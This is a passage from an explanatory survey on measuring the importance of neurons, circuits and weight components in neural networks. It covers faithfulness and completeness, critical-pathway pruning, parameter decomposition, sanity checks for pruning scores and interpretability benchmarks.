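Researchers can apply the same two tests to a whole circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a pair of measures from earlier work. Let m be the strength of the behaviour, such as the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has":

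faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m with nothing working) / (m intact − m with nothing working)

completeness = (m with only the rest working − m with nothing working) / (m intact − m with nothing working)

"Nothing working" means that every candidate part outputs its average value. Suppose m is 5 in the intact model, 1 with nothing working, 4.6 with only the circuit working and 1.4 with only the rest working. Faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9, and completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a lower value is better and because the measure is unrelated to the completeness of conductance.

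If the proposed circuit is A alone, faithfulness and completeness are both 1 in the OR case, so the circuit works but omits a backup unit. Both scores are 0 in the AND case because the circuit omits a unit that A needs. A circuit containing both units has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0 in either case. Reporting only faithfulness would hide the missing backup. Self-repair causes the same problem in language models.

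### The right output by the wrong route

A group of neurons can also pass the test for sufficiency without having produced the original output. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, examined a popular way to explain a prediction, which is to prune the network to the smallest set of neurons that still gives the same output for that input. This set is called the critical pathway, but it can include neurons that had nothing to do with the original prediction.

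For example, suppose neuron P outputs 2 and neuron N outputs 3. Neuron D is a ReLU that receives P − N = −1, so it outputs 0. The network's output is N + 1.5 × D = 3, all of it from N. If someone deletes N, D receives 2 instead of −1, so it outputs 2 and the network's output is 1.5 × 2 = 3. P and D now produce the same network output that N did, even though D output 0 in the intact network.

Khakzar and colleagues built an algorithm that looks for such solutions on purpose:

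1. For the chosen input, score each neuron by the absolute value of gradient times activation.
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest score, but skip any neuron whose score is zero.
3. Score the remaining neurons again in the pruned network, and repeat until only the chosen number are left.

The key step is to skip neurons that score zero. An inactive neuron scores zero, so ordinary pruning would remove it early. Here it stays in the network while active neurons are removed, and some of those removals end the inhibition that kept it off. It then scores above zero and can be among the neurons that remain after pruning.

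The researchers ran the algorithm on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures, keeping 10% of the neurons. About 69% of the neurons it kept had been inactive in the intact network.

Because the algorithm is designed to go wrong, this result proves only that preserving the output isn't a strong enough requirement, not how often ordinary pruning fails. To examine ordinary pruning, Khakzar and colleagues tested an existing method, distillation guided routing, which learns a gate for each neuron. When every gate started at 1, about 8% of the neurons it selected had been inactive in the intact network. When the gates started at random values, the selected neurons differed much more from those active in the intact network. Even a method that isn't designed to mislead can therefore give an explanation that depends on an arbitrary choice of starting values.

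Their alternative ranks neurons by how much each contributes in the intact network. One version uses the same score as step 1 of the misleading algorithm, but computes it once, before deleting anything. The other applies integrated gradients to the neurons, starting from activations of zero. Both give an inactive neuron a score of zero.

To see what the selected neurons responded to, the researchers generated images that maximised the output of a network restricted to those neurons, which were 2% of the total. For a photograph of figs, the images generated from neurons chosen by contribution showed figs. Those generated from neurons chosen by pruning looked something like noise, except when the gates had started at 1. These images are suggestive, but there are only a few, and the reader has to judge them by eye.

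Counting inactive neurons also favours scores that give such neurons zero by definition. Whether an inactive neuron is irrelevant depends on what it is compared with. If a "wolf" neuron stays off for a picture of a dog, it contributes nothing relative to a network where it is also off, but its inactivity may be the main reason the network answered "dog" when the comparison is with a picture of a wolf.

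Compression scores can be misleading when used as explanations. The scores that engineers recompute after each deletion describe the pruned network, but explaining the original network's prediction requires scores from the original network. Retraining makes the difference larger because it also changes the surviving weights.

A pruned network can still suggest an explanation. Before accepting it, researchers should compare the surviving units' activations with those in the intact run. In the example, this would reveal the problem, because D's activation is 2 instead of 0. It also helps to set deleted neurons to typical values instead of zero. Holding N near 3 would have kept D off.

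### When a unit is the wrong thing to score

The network's own units may not be the right parts to explain it with, although we have assumed so far that they are. A feature is something the network represents, such as the subject of a sentence being plural. It may be spread over many units, and each unit may carry parts of many features.

Suppose two units carry two features, x and y. Unit 1 outputs x + y and unit 2 outputs x − y. The next layer recovers x as half the sum of the two outputs and y as half the difference. With x = 3 and y = 1:

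| Change | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Recovered x | Recovered y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Set unit 1 to 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Set unit 2 to 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove y from both units | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Removing either unit spoils both features, so every removal score will correctly show that both units matter for x and for y. But these scores don't help distinguish how the network handles x from how it handles y. The last row separates the two features by changing a combination of the units. Networks may also represent more features than they have units, in which case the features can't each have their own unit.

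Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) ran into this problem in *On the creation of narrow AI* while trying to turn general networks into specialised ones. If each skill had its own neurons, they could keep the neurons for the skill they wanted and delete the rest.

They first tried this with small networks that had learned to compute whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a string was odd or even. Two of the tasks, P and Q, each used nine positions and shared none. The researchers scored every neuron by how much removing it changed the loss on P, then deleted the lowest-scoring ones. They also tested how much accuracy brief further training could restore.

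In many networks, the two tasks were entangled, meaning that they relied on some of the same neurons. After the researchers deleted as many neurons as they could while keeping P recoverable to 98% accuracy, they could often recover some of the network's accuracy on Q as well. Some neurons had high scores for most of the tasks, including tasks with no positions in common. But the amount of entanglement varied with the random numbers used at the start of training, and in some networks, pruning for P permanently removed the ability to do Q.

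The researchers could also reduce it by training the networks further on P alone, with a penalty on the L2 norm of each neuron's weights, which pushes whole neurons towards zero. Afterwards, they could delete more neurons without losing P, and they could not recover Q at any level of pruning. Part of this may be ordinary forgetting, because the extra training did not include Q.

They then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to specialise it in Python code. They scored its neurons and the individual numbers in the running total with a first-order estimate of the change in loss on Python files. Deleting the lowest-scoring parts was better than deleting random ones at first, but the gap closed with further training. In one comparison, they removed half the neurons and a fifth of the numbers in the running total. By the time the model pruned by score had recovered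 its original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned one had reached 1.301.

Michaud and colleagues conclude that the features needed for Python don't seem to be in a separate set of "Python" neurons, at least not one they can find with their score. The language-model result is weaker evidence for this than the result on small networks. Retraining can rebuild a skill regardless of where it was stored, as Asiaee's randomly pruned image classifier showed, so equal performance after retraining is little evidence of where the skill was before. The score's early advantage suggests that some neurons did matter more for Python than others.

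The score was also poor for part of the model. On a logarithmic scale, its correlation with the measured effect of removal was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for the numbers in the running total. The researchers also used a simple pruning method and tested the language models only on Python.

### Learning the parts and their importance together

If the given units are the wrong parts, one option is to look for better ones. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, with the aim that the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input. It learns an importance score for each component at the same time.

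In the example above, the next layer recovers x with weights 0.5 and 0.5, and y with weights 0.5 and −0.5. Each pair of weights is a natural component, although both pairs read from both units. When y is 0, the two units have equal outputs, so the two terms in the y component cancel and deleting that component changes nothing.

Braun and colleagues proposed the first version of the method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports three practical problems with APD. Each component took as much memory as the whole network. Users had to choose in advance how many components would be active on each input. APD estimated importance from gradients, which are often poor guides to the effect of removing a component.

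Their replacement, SPD, works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents. Each one detects a single pattern in the matrix's input and adds a single pattern to its output. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.
2. Train small additional networks to predict a causal importance, g, for each subcomponent on each input. A value of 0 means that the subcomponent can shrink by any amount without changing the output, and 1 means that it can't shrink at all.
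3. Multiply each subcomponent by g + (1 − g) × r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 0.3 and r is 0.5, the subcomponent keeps 65% of its strength.
4. Run the network with these weakened subcomponents and compare its output with the original.

Training adjusts the subcomponents and the predicted importances together to reduce

loss = mismatch with the original weights + β₁ × change in output + β₂ × change in output when only one layer is weakened + β₃ × sum of gᵖ

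The β values set the balance between the terms, and p is a positive number. Without the last term, the method could give every subcomponent an importance of 1 and weaken none of them. Without the terms for the output, it could give every subcomponent an importance of 0.

This definition is stricter than single removal because the output has to be preserved under many combinations of weakened parts. In the AND case, weakening either unit lowers the output, so both need an importance of 1. In the OR case, the output stays at 1 as long as the remaining strengths of A and B add up to at least 1, so their importances must also add up to at least 1. Neither the removal test nor the Shapley value both separates these cases and shows that the OR units matter. The penalty, not the network, determines how A and B split their total importance. With p above 1, it favours 0.5 each, and with p below 1,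 it favours giving it all to one unit.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks whose workings they largely knew. One network represented five features in two dimensions. SPD could use up to 20 subcomponents but used only five, and these matched the five columns of the weight matrix almost exactly in direction and length. APD's components had been about 10% too short.

Another network used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, so it couldn't give each function its own neuron. SPD split the weights entering the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one for each function, and each subcomponent was spread over several neurons. A ranking of the 50 neurons could not have revealed this structure.

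The result is less clear for the weights leaving those neurons. APD split them into 100 parts, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that act together as one. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that SPD is right because its parts reproduce the original computation more closely, but they were unsure of the answer beforehand. The result also depends on β₃. If it is too small, several subcomponents share one function, and if it is too large, the importances fall below 1 and the output gets worse.

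### Parameter decomposition in a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Random weakening rarely hits the combination of amounts that changes the output most, so the new version, VPD, also uses gradients to search for that combination within the limits set by g. It also penalizes subcomponents that are important on many inputs, to stop one subcomponent from doing several unrelated jobs. The full objective has five terms: the change in output under random weakening, the change under the worst weakening found, the total importance, the frequency of use, and the mismatch with the original weights.

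VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available but used only 9,972. On average, 205 of them had an importance above zero at each position in the text. In another test, the researchers made between half and four times as many subcomponents available as in the main run, and the number used stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. This is reassuring, because if the subcomponents were artifacts of the method, the number used would probably have grown with the number available.

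Some subcomponents also had clear roles. One pair, in the weights that control attention, made several attention heads attend to recent words. Removing one member of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent words, while removing most of the other subcomponents of the same matrix had little effect. Scoring the heads one at a time would have divided this function among several heads.

But the decomposition reproduces the model only approximately. The original model's loss was 2.71. The loss rose to 2.84 with random weakening, and to 3.02 when the researchers kept only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5. The original model had reached a loss of 2.84 after about 27% of its training, and 3.02 after 8%.

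The search for damaging combinations reveals a bigger weakness. The table shows how far the model's predictions moved from the original, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities are identical:

| Steps of searching for the worst weakening | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A long enough search found ways to wreck the model's output by weakening only subcomponents that VPD had scored as unimportant. So a low importance score means only that the output mostly survived the combinations tried in training, not that the subcomponent is safe to remove in every combination. Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider perfect robustness desirable, since a thorough search can exploit random noise in parts that are effectively inactive. They think much more robustness is achievable, but have no firm answer to how robust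 an explanation needs to be.

The researchers also used the decomposition to edit the model. They changed one subcomponent by hand so that the model completed emoticons with the letter "o". Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked a favourable case. The edit shows that the subcomponent affects how the model completes emoticons, as its importance score implied, but it doesn't show that decomposition is the best way to change a model.

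The score also has limits. The importances come from a trained network, which can be wrong, and they are mostly close to all-or-nothing, although real effects vary in size. Each subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix, so researchers still have to work out which ones form a larger mechanism. The model studied is also tiny by current standards, with 67 million parameters.

### The case for neurons

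Arora and colleagues argue that researchers have given up on neurons too early. Many studies of circuits use sparse autoencoders instead, usually because a circuit of neurons is expected to be far too large. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time.

The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts where the verb must agree with the subject. For each of four sentence patterns, they scored the candidate parts on 300 matched pairs, such as "The parents" and "The parent". They kept the highest-scoring parts, set the others to their averages, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs.

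Much of the reason neurons seemed worse in earlier comparisons is that those studies scored the outputs of a neuron layer, each of which mixes all the neurons in that layer. Scoring the neurons' activations before they are mixed gave circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the model applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which favors lining features up with neurons during training. The mixed outputs have no such link to individual features.

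With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features. RelP, the adjusted gradient method described earlier, needed only one backward pass instead of ten, and with it about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, about as good as autoencoder features. A poor attribution method can therefore make a set of parts look unsuitable because it ranks them badly.

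Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with high scores, picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted those into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

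This is good evidence that some individual neurons have understandable effects, but weaker evidence that the whole circuit is understandable, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and left out most of the 257. One of their six groups, "state", didn't change the top answer. They acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The agreement prompts are also short and follow templates, so a behaviour with more varied inputs may need many more neurons.

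These findings conflict less with those of Michaud and colleagues than they seem to, because a behaviour can depend on only 200 neurons even if all of them also contribute to other tasks. An explanation of the behaviour could focus on those neurons, but deleting them to remove the behaviour would also impair the other tasks. In the example with x and y, two units are enough to explain how the network recovers x, but deleting them would remove y as well as x.

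It is also still unclear whether parameter decomposition works better than using neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, which are learned replacements for neuron layers, but not with circuits of the model's own neurons. Neurons need no extra training and no approximate copy of the model, so they are a sensible place to start, provided that researchers score the activations before they are mixed and report both faithfulness and completeness. Learning new components becomes worth the extra work when the neuron circuit is too large to follow or when the explanation has to separate functions that share neurons.

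## Checking that a score measured what was wanted

Any formula for importance produces a ranking, even if it measures the wrong thing. Six tests help to show whether a ranking deserves trust:

| Test | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare the score with random and magnitude rankings | It does no better than chance, or than sorting by size |
| 2. Remove parts from both ends of the ranking and plot the damage | The two curves run together or cross |
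| 3. Repeat with fresh data and new random seeds | Different parts come out on top |
| 4. Change the replacement value | Parts move a long way up or down the ranking |
| 5. Remove the whole chosen set together | The damage is far greater than the single scores suggested |
| 6. Measure again after repair, if repair is part of the plan | Networks that looked better before repair are no better after it |

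### A fair random ranking

In a small experiment from their 2019 study, Molchanov and colleagues removed filters from a ResNet-20 that classified 92% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, fine-tuning the network as they went. They also trained new networks of the same shapes from random weights. The table gives the accuracy of the pruned and new networks by the share of filters kept in the pruned layers.

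| Ranking | 70% kept | 70%, new weights | 35% kept | 35%, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.22% | 86.28% | 71.49% | 77.90% |
| Magnitude | 86.93% | 80.97% | 62.03% | 62.08% |
| First-order | 91.52% | 89.56% | 89.78% | 88.17% |
| Measured damage | 91.61% | 89.55% | 89.72% | 88.25% |

Magnitude did worse than random removal here, so a new score that beat only magnitude might still be no better than chance.

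When a pruned network is trained from new weights, the number of filters kept in each layer matters, but which filters were kept does not. With 35% of the filters remaining, pruning by the first-order score did 18 points better than random removal, and it still did 10 points better after training from new weights. Much of the score's advantage therefore probably came from removing the right number of filters from each layer, although the random results varied a lot between runs.

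*What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) recommends comparing a new score with two random baselines. One removes parts at random from the whole network, and the other removes them at random within each layer, in the same share as the new score does. The paper also recommends a similar pair of baselines that remove parts by magnitude. If a score beats the first random baseline but only ties with the second, its advantage comes from how much it removes from each layer, not from which parts it removes there.

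### Shuffled and random masks

In 2020, Frankle and colleagues found that four scores computed before training (SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and magnitude) failed the second comparison in the shuffling test described earlier. Giving the surviving connections new random starting values made no difference either.

Frankle and colleagues traced the useful information in magnitude scores to differences in weight size between layers. The usual way of choosing random weights gives some layers larger weights than others. When they gave every layer the same spread of weights, deleting weights by magnitude removed the same share from each layer and did no better than random deletion.

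In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) independently reached a similar conclusion. They scored the weights on data with random labels and scrambled pixels, then trained the pruned networks on the real data. They tested SNIP, GraSP and the lottery-ticket method, which trains a network, keeps its largest weights and resets them to their starting values. All three methods produced networks as accurate as those pruned using scores from the real data.

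They then did without a score altogether and deleted weights at random, keeping a smaller share in deeper layers. In a ResNet, the share kept in layer l out of L was proportional to

(L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1)

With ten layers, this gives 110 for the first and 2 for the last, so the first layer keeps 55 times as large a share of its weights as the last. When Su and colleagues removed 95% of ResNet-32's weights this way, the network reached 91.60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.20% for SNIP, 91.37% for the lottery-ticket method and 91.80% for GraSP. GraSP also did better than the random networks when 98% of VGG-19's weights were removed, reaching 57.08% on a harder set of images, compared with 55.87%.

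One method did pass their checks. It prunes a trained network by magnitude, keeps the trained values and repeats the full training schedule. With 90% of the weights removed, ResNet-32 reached 94.14% accuracy. Shuffling the values among the surviving connections lowered this to 92.38%, and using only half the data in the pruning step lowered it to 93.01%. But both changes also spoil the trained values, so the drops don't prove that the choice of connections mattered. Frankle and colleagues provide better evidence that it does, since they found that shuffling the masks of networks pruned by magnitude after training lowered accuracy.

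Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, offer a partial explanation for the failures. They found that the distribution of the surviving weights hardly changed when they shuffled the mask or drew new weights.

A more recent method does better. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports that networks chosen by its search consistently beat versions with shuffled masks on ResNet-20, especially when few weights remained. The search kept roughly the same share of each layer as other methods, which suggests that its advantage came from the individual weights it chose. The failures of 2020 may therefore reflect weaknesses in those four scores more than a limit of early pruning in general.

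### Both ends of the ranking

The second test plots accuracy against the number of parts removed, for three removal orders: lowest scores first, highest scores first, and random. If the ranking is useful, accuracy falls slowest when the lowest-scoring parts are removed first and fastest when the highest-scoring parts are removed first, with random order in between. With a signed score such as conductance, removing the most negative units should raise the output.

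Frankle and colleagues ran a version of this test by deleting the weights that each method rated most important. Accuracy fell for SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude, as it should. With GraSP, networks were equally accurate whether they kept the weights it rated best or worst. Deleting the weights whose GraSP scores were closest to zero improved accuracy, which suggests that the size of the score was more useful than its sign.

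The curves have to extend to the point where accuracy drops. Random deletion can remove a fifth of VGG-16's weights without reducing accuracy, so almost any ranking will look good up to that point. Blalock and colleagues recommend measuring at least five points, such as networks 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times smaller than the original. In one of their tests, a first-order score beat every other method until the network was about 10 times smaller, after which magnitude did better.

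### Fresh data and new seeds

Molchanov and colleagues checked whether their measured removal scores depended on the images they had used. They removed each filter in turn and recorded the damage, once on training images and once on test images. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 95.67%. They also used the test images to repeat their comparison of estimated scores with measured damage. The correlations changed by 0.04 on average, and the methods ranked in the same order.

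This is good evidence of stability for images of the same kind, but it doesn't show what would happen with different calibration data. A high correlation over all filters can also hide changes near the cut-off, where many scores are almost equal. Someone who plans to remove 100 filters should also count how many appear on both lists.

Random seeds can matter more than the choice of score. Blalock and colleagues computed a first-order score on a single small batch of images and used it to prune a network to one-sixteenth of its size. The pruned network's accuracy was 88% with one seed and 61% with another.

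Researchers should also test a score on networks from separate training runs. Filter 12 in one network has no counterpart in another, so it makes sense to compare conclusions instead of lists of filters. Blalock and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet-56 with different learning rates. On one copy, ranking weights across the whole network and ranking them within each layer worked about equally well. On the other, ranking across the whole network was better at high compression. Reporting only the change in accuracy doesn't correct for the difference between copies. Measured that way, ranking within layers on one copy seemed better than ranking across the network on the other, although it was never better when both methods started from the same copy.

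### Other replacement values, and the whole set at once

If a unit ranks near the top when you replace its value with zero but near the bottom when you replace it with the mean, the unit matters mainly for its constant contribution, like unit A in the four-unit network.

Other disagreements arise because the choice of replacement changes what the score measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) points this out for the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. If researchers replace a name with a random one, the score measures how the model favors the right name over an unrelated one. If they swap Mary and John, it measures how the model tells the two apart. A head could matter for one and not the other, so researchers should say which replacement they used.

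The fifth test is to remove the whole chosen set and compare the damage with the parts' individual scores, and with the damage from removing random sets that have the same number of parts in each layer. Molchanov and colleagues tried every combination of filters in the first layer of a small network. When they removed only a few filters, the best combination was not much better than repeatedly deleting the least damaging filter and measuring again. In ResNet-18, though, measuring once and deleting filters in that order was clearly worse than measuring again between deletions.

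### When the test repeats the score

Researchers often validate a fast score by comparing it with the measured effect of removal, which can be circular. Molchanov and colleagues designed their first-order score to estimate the damage from removing one filter, so its high correlation with that damage shows that the estimate is accurate and can replace the slower measurement. The correlation doesn't show that this damage is what an engineer or an interpreter needs to know. The same comparison can also give a poor rating to a score designed to measure something else, as it did with conductance.

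To avoid circular reasoning, the test has to use something that the score doesn't approximate. For compression, the test can measure accuracy after the planned number of deletions and the planned repair. For explanation, it can use a network that researchers trained to have a known mechanism.

### Damage before retraining and accuracy after it

Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, tested the assumption behind most scores based on the loss. Oracle pruning removes the set of parts whose removal raises the training loss least. Using it before retraining makes sense only if the pruned networks whose loss rose least also have the best accuracy after retraining.

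Feng and colleagues trained about 37,000 networks to test how closely a pruned network's training loss before retraining is related to its test accuracy afterward. For each type of network, they removed many different equal-sized sets of parts. They recorded each pruned network's training loss, retrained it, and recorded its test accuracy. They then calculated the Kendall correlation between the two measurements.

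This correlation compares every pair of networks. Five networks, for example, form ten pairs. If the network with the lower loss has the higher accuracy in eight pairs and the lower accuracy in two, the correlation is (2 − 8)/10 = −0.6. A useful criterion should therefore give a clearly negative correlation. Feng and colleagues required a value below −0.2 with a p-value under 5%.

They started with a digit classifier that has three convolutional layers of ten filters each. There are only 252 ways to remove half the filters from one layer, so they could try them all.

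| Share of one layer removed | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.60 | −0.76 | −0.71 |
| 50% | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.60 |
| 80% | +0.24 | −0.44 | −0.09 |

The assumption held for light pruning of a single layer. Removing half of two layers gave a correlation between −0.01 and −0.26, and removing half of all three layers gave −0.14. The correlation also weakened on harder images and in deeper or wider versions of the network.

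In larger networks, they tested random samples of the possible sets, usually removing half the filters in each layer they pruned:

| Network and data | Correlation with final accuracy | Networks that ended up better than the one with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 25.3% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 71.2% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.19 | 36.9% |

None of the correlations is close to −0.2. Feng and colleagues interpret the last column as a comparison with random pruning, where 50% would mean no advantage. But each percentage depends on the final rank of a single network. If loss and accuracy were unrelated, that network could have any rank, so 25.3% is weak evidence of an advantage, as 71.2% is of a disadvantage.

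They also pruned ten copies of ViT-B/16, an image classifier built from attention layers. The correlation was 0.16, with a p-value of 60%. Before retraining, the pruned copies had training losses between 6.98 and 7.07, all worse than the 6.91 that a network would get by giving all 1,000 ImageNet classes the same probability. Such small differences between badly damaged networks could hardly predict anything.

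The largest model was TinyLLaVA-3.1B, which answers questions about images. Feng and colleagues pruned it in four ways, and the two versions with the lowest loss after pruning had the lowest average scores after retraining. But all four averages were within half a point of one another, and each version was trained only once.

In an appendix, Feng and colleagues apply the same test to two common scores, using ResNet-50 and CIFAR-100. The correlation with final accuracy was −0.006 for the magnitude of the removed weights (p = 0.91) and 0.046 for their first-order score (p = 0.39). Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, so neither supports a conclusion about direction, although Feng and colleagues read the first as consistent with the idea behind magnitude pruning and the second as contradicting the idea behind the first-order score. When they pruned in five rounds with retraining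 in between, one of 20 correlations had a p-value below 5%, the number expected by chance.

The study is strong evidence that, among random sets of filters, the damage before retraining poorly predicts accuracy afterwards. It is weaker evidence about sets chosen by a good score, because removing these may do far less damage than removing any set in a random sample. Feng and colleagues also fixed the share of each layer to remove within each experiment. In the ResNet-20 experiment described above, where those shares could vary with the scores, pruning by measured damage gave 89.72% accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 71.49% for random pruning.

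The two results are compatible if measured damage is a good guide to how much to remove from each layer, but a poor guide to which filters to remove within a layer when the network will be retrained. Asiaee's experiment on DeiT-Tiny fits this reading, since random deletion within one layer did as well as any other method after retraining.

Feng and colleagues also found that accuracy after a tenth of the retraining was strongly correlated with accuracy after all of it. An engineer could therefore prune a network in several ways, retrain each version briefly, and continue with the best. The researchers accept that the damage from pruning is still a sound criterion when the network is not retrained, as the success of SparseGPT suggests.

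### Comparing results from different papers

Even a well-tested score is hard to compare with others if every paper uses its own set-up. Blalock and colleagues examined 81 papers on pruning, which used 49 datasets and 132 architectures. More than a quarter of the papers did not compare their method with any other pruning method. Three papers put the number of operations AlexNet needs for one image at 371 million, 724 million and 1,500 million respectively. Some papers used "percent pruned" for the share of weights removed, and others used it for the share that remained.

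The choice of measure can also change which method looks better. When Blalock and colleagues pruned ResNet-18, ranking weights across the whole network gave better accuracy than ranking them within each layer for a given number of remaining weights, but worse accuracy for a given amount of computation.

Later work suggests the problem has persisted. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2023) reports that several papers used poor training settings in their pruning experiments, which distorted the comparisons. *A Comprehensive Study of Structural Pruning for Vision Models* (2024) still found no standard benchmarks for removing whole filters and other structures.

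### A shared benchmark for explanations

Since 2025, interpretability researchers have had a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), built by Mueller and colleagues. Its four tasks are naming the person who receives something, simple arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models include GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. Everyone uses the same pairs of original and counterfactual prompts, and the organisers keep some test prompts private.

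A score can explain how a model does a task only if the model can do it. GPT-2 small named the right person in 92% of cases but answered only 3% of the science questions, so a ranking of its units by their importance for those questions would mean very little.

For circuits, the benchmark tests a ranking at ten sizes, from the top 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. Everything outside the circuit gets its value from the counterfactual prompt. Mueller and colleagues then measure faithfulness, defined as in the previous section, and summarise it in two ways:

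- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best.

Suppose one method finds circuits with a faithfulness of about 1.2 at nearly every size, because they leave out parts that work against the behaviour, and another finds circuits with a faithfulness of about 0.8. Their CPRs are about 1.2 and 0.8, but both have a CMD of about 0.2. CPR is better for finding the parts that help, and CMD for finding everything that shapes the behaviour. In both scores, circuits with less than a tenth of the connections account for only a tenth of the area, although they are the easiest to understand, so it is worth looking at the faithfulness curve as well.

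Attribution methods and methods that learn which parts to mask did best at finding circuits. A second part of the benchmark tests how well methods locate a piece of information in a model. Distributed alignment search, a supervised method, did best there, while sparse autoencoder features were no better than the model's own neurons.

The circuit test is partly circular too, because it replaces activations with counterfactual ones, and attribution patching estimates the effect of that replacement. Mueller and colleagues therefore also trained a model to contain a known circuit and checked whether each method ranked that circuit's connections above the others. This check doesn't depend on removal, though a circuit trained into a model may be tidier than one that develops by itself.

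*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well for finding circuits in a competition on the same benchmark.

### What to report

Anyone who publishes an importance score should give:

- the six choices that define it, including the kind of unit and the replacement value
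- the source and amount of the data used to compute it
- results for random and magnitude rankings, with and without the same share removed from each layer
- damage curves from both ends of the ranking, with the accuracy itself and not just the change
- the average and spread over several seeds, on at least three combinations of network and dataset
- how far the ranking changes with a second replacement value
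- the damage from removing the whole set, before and after any repair
- for compression, the number of weights left, the computation needed and the measured running time
- for explanation, faithfulness and completeness on inputs that played no part in the scoring
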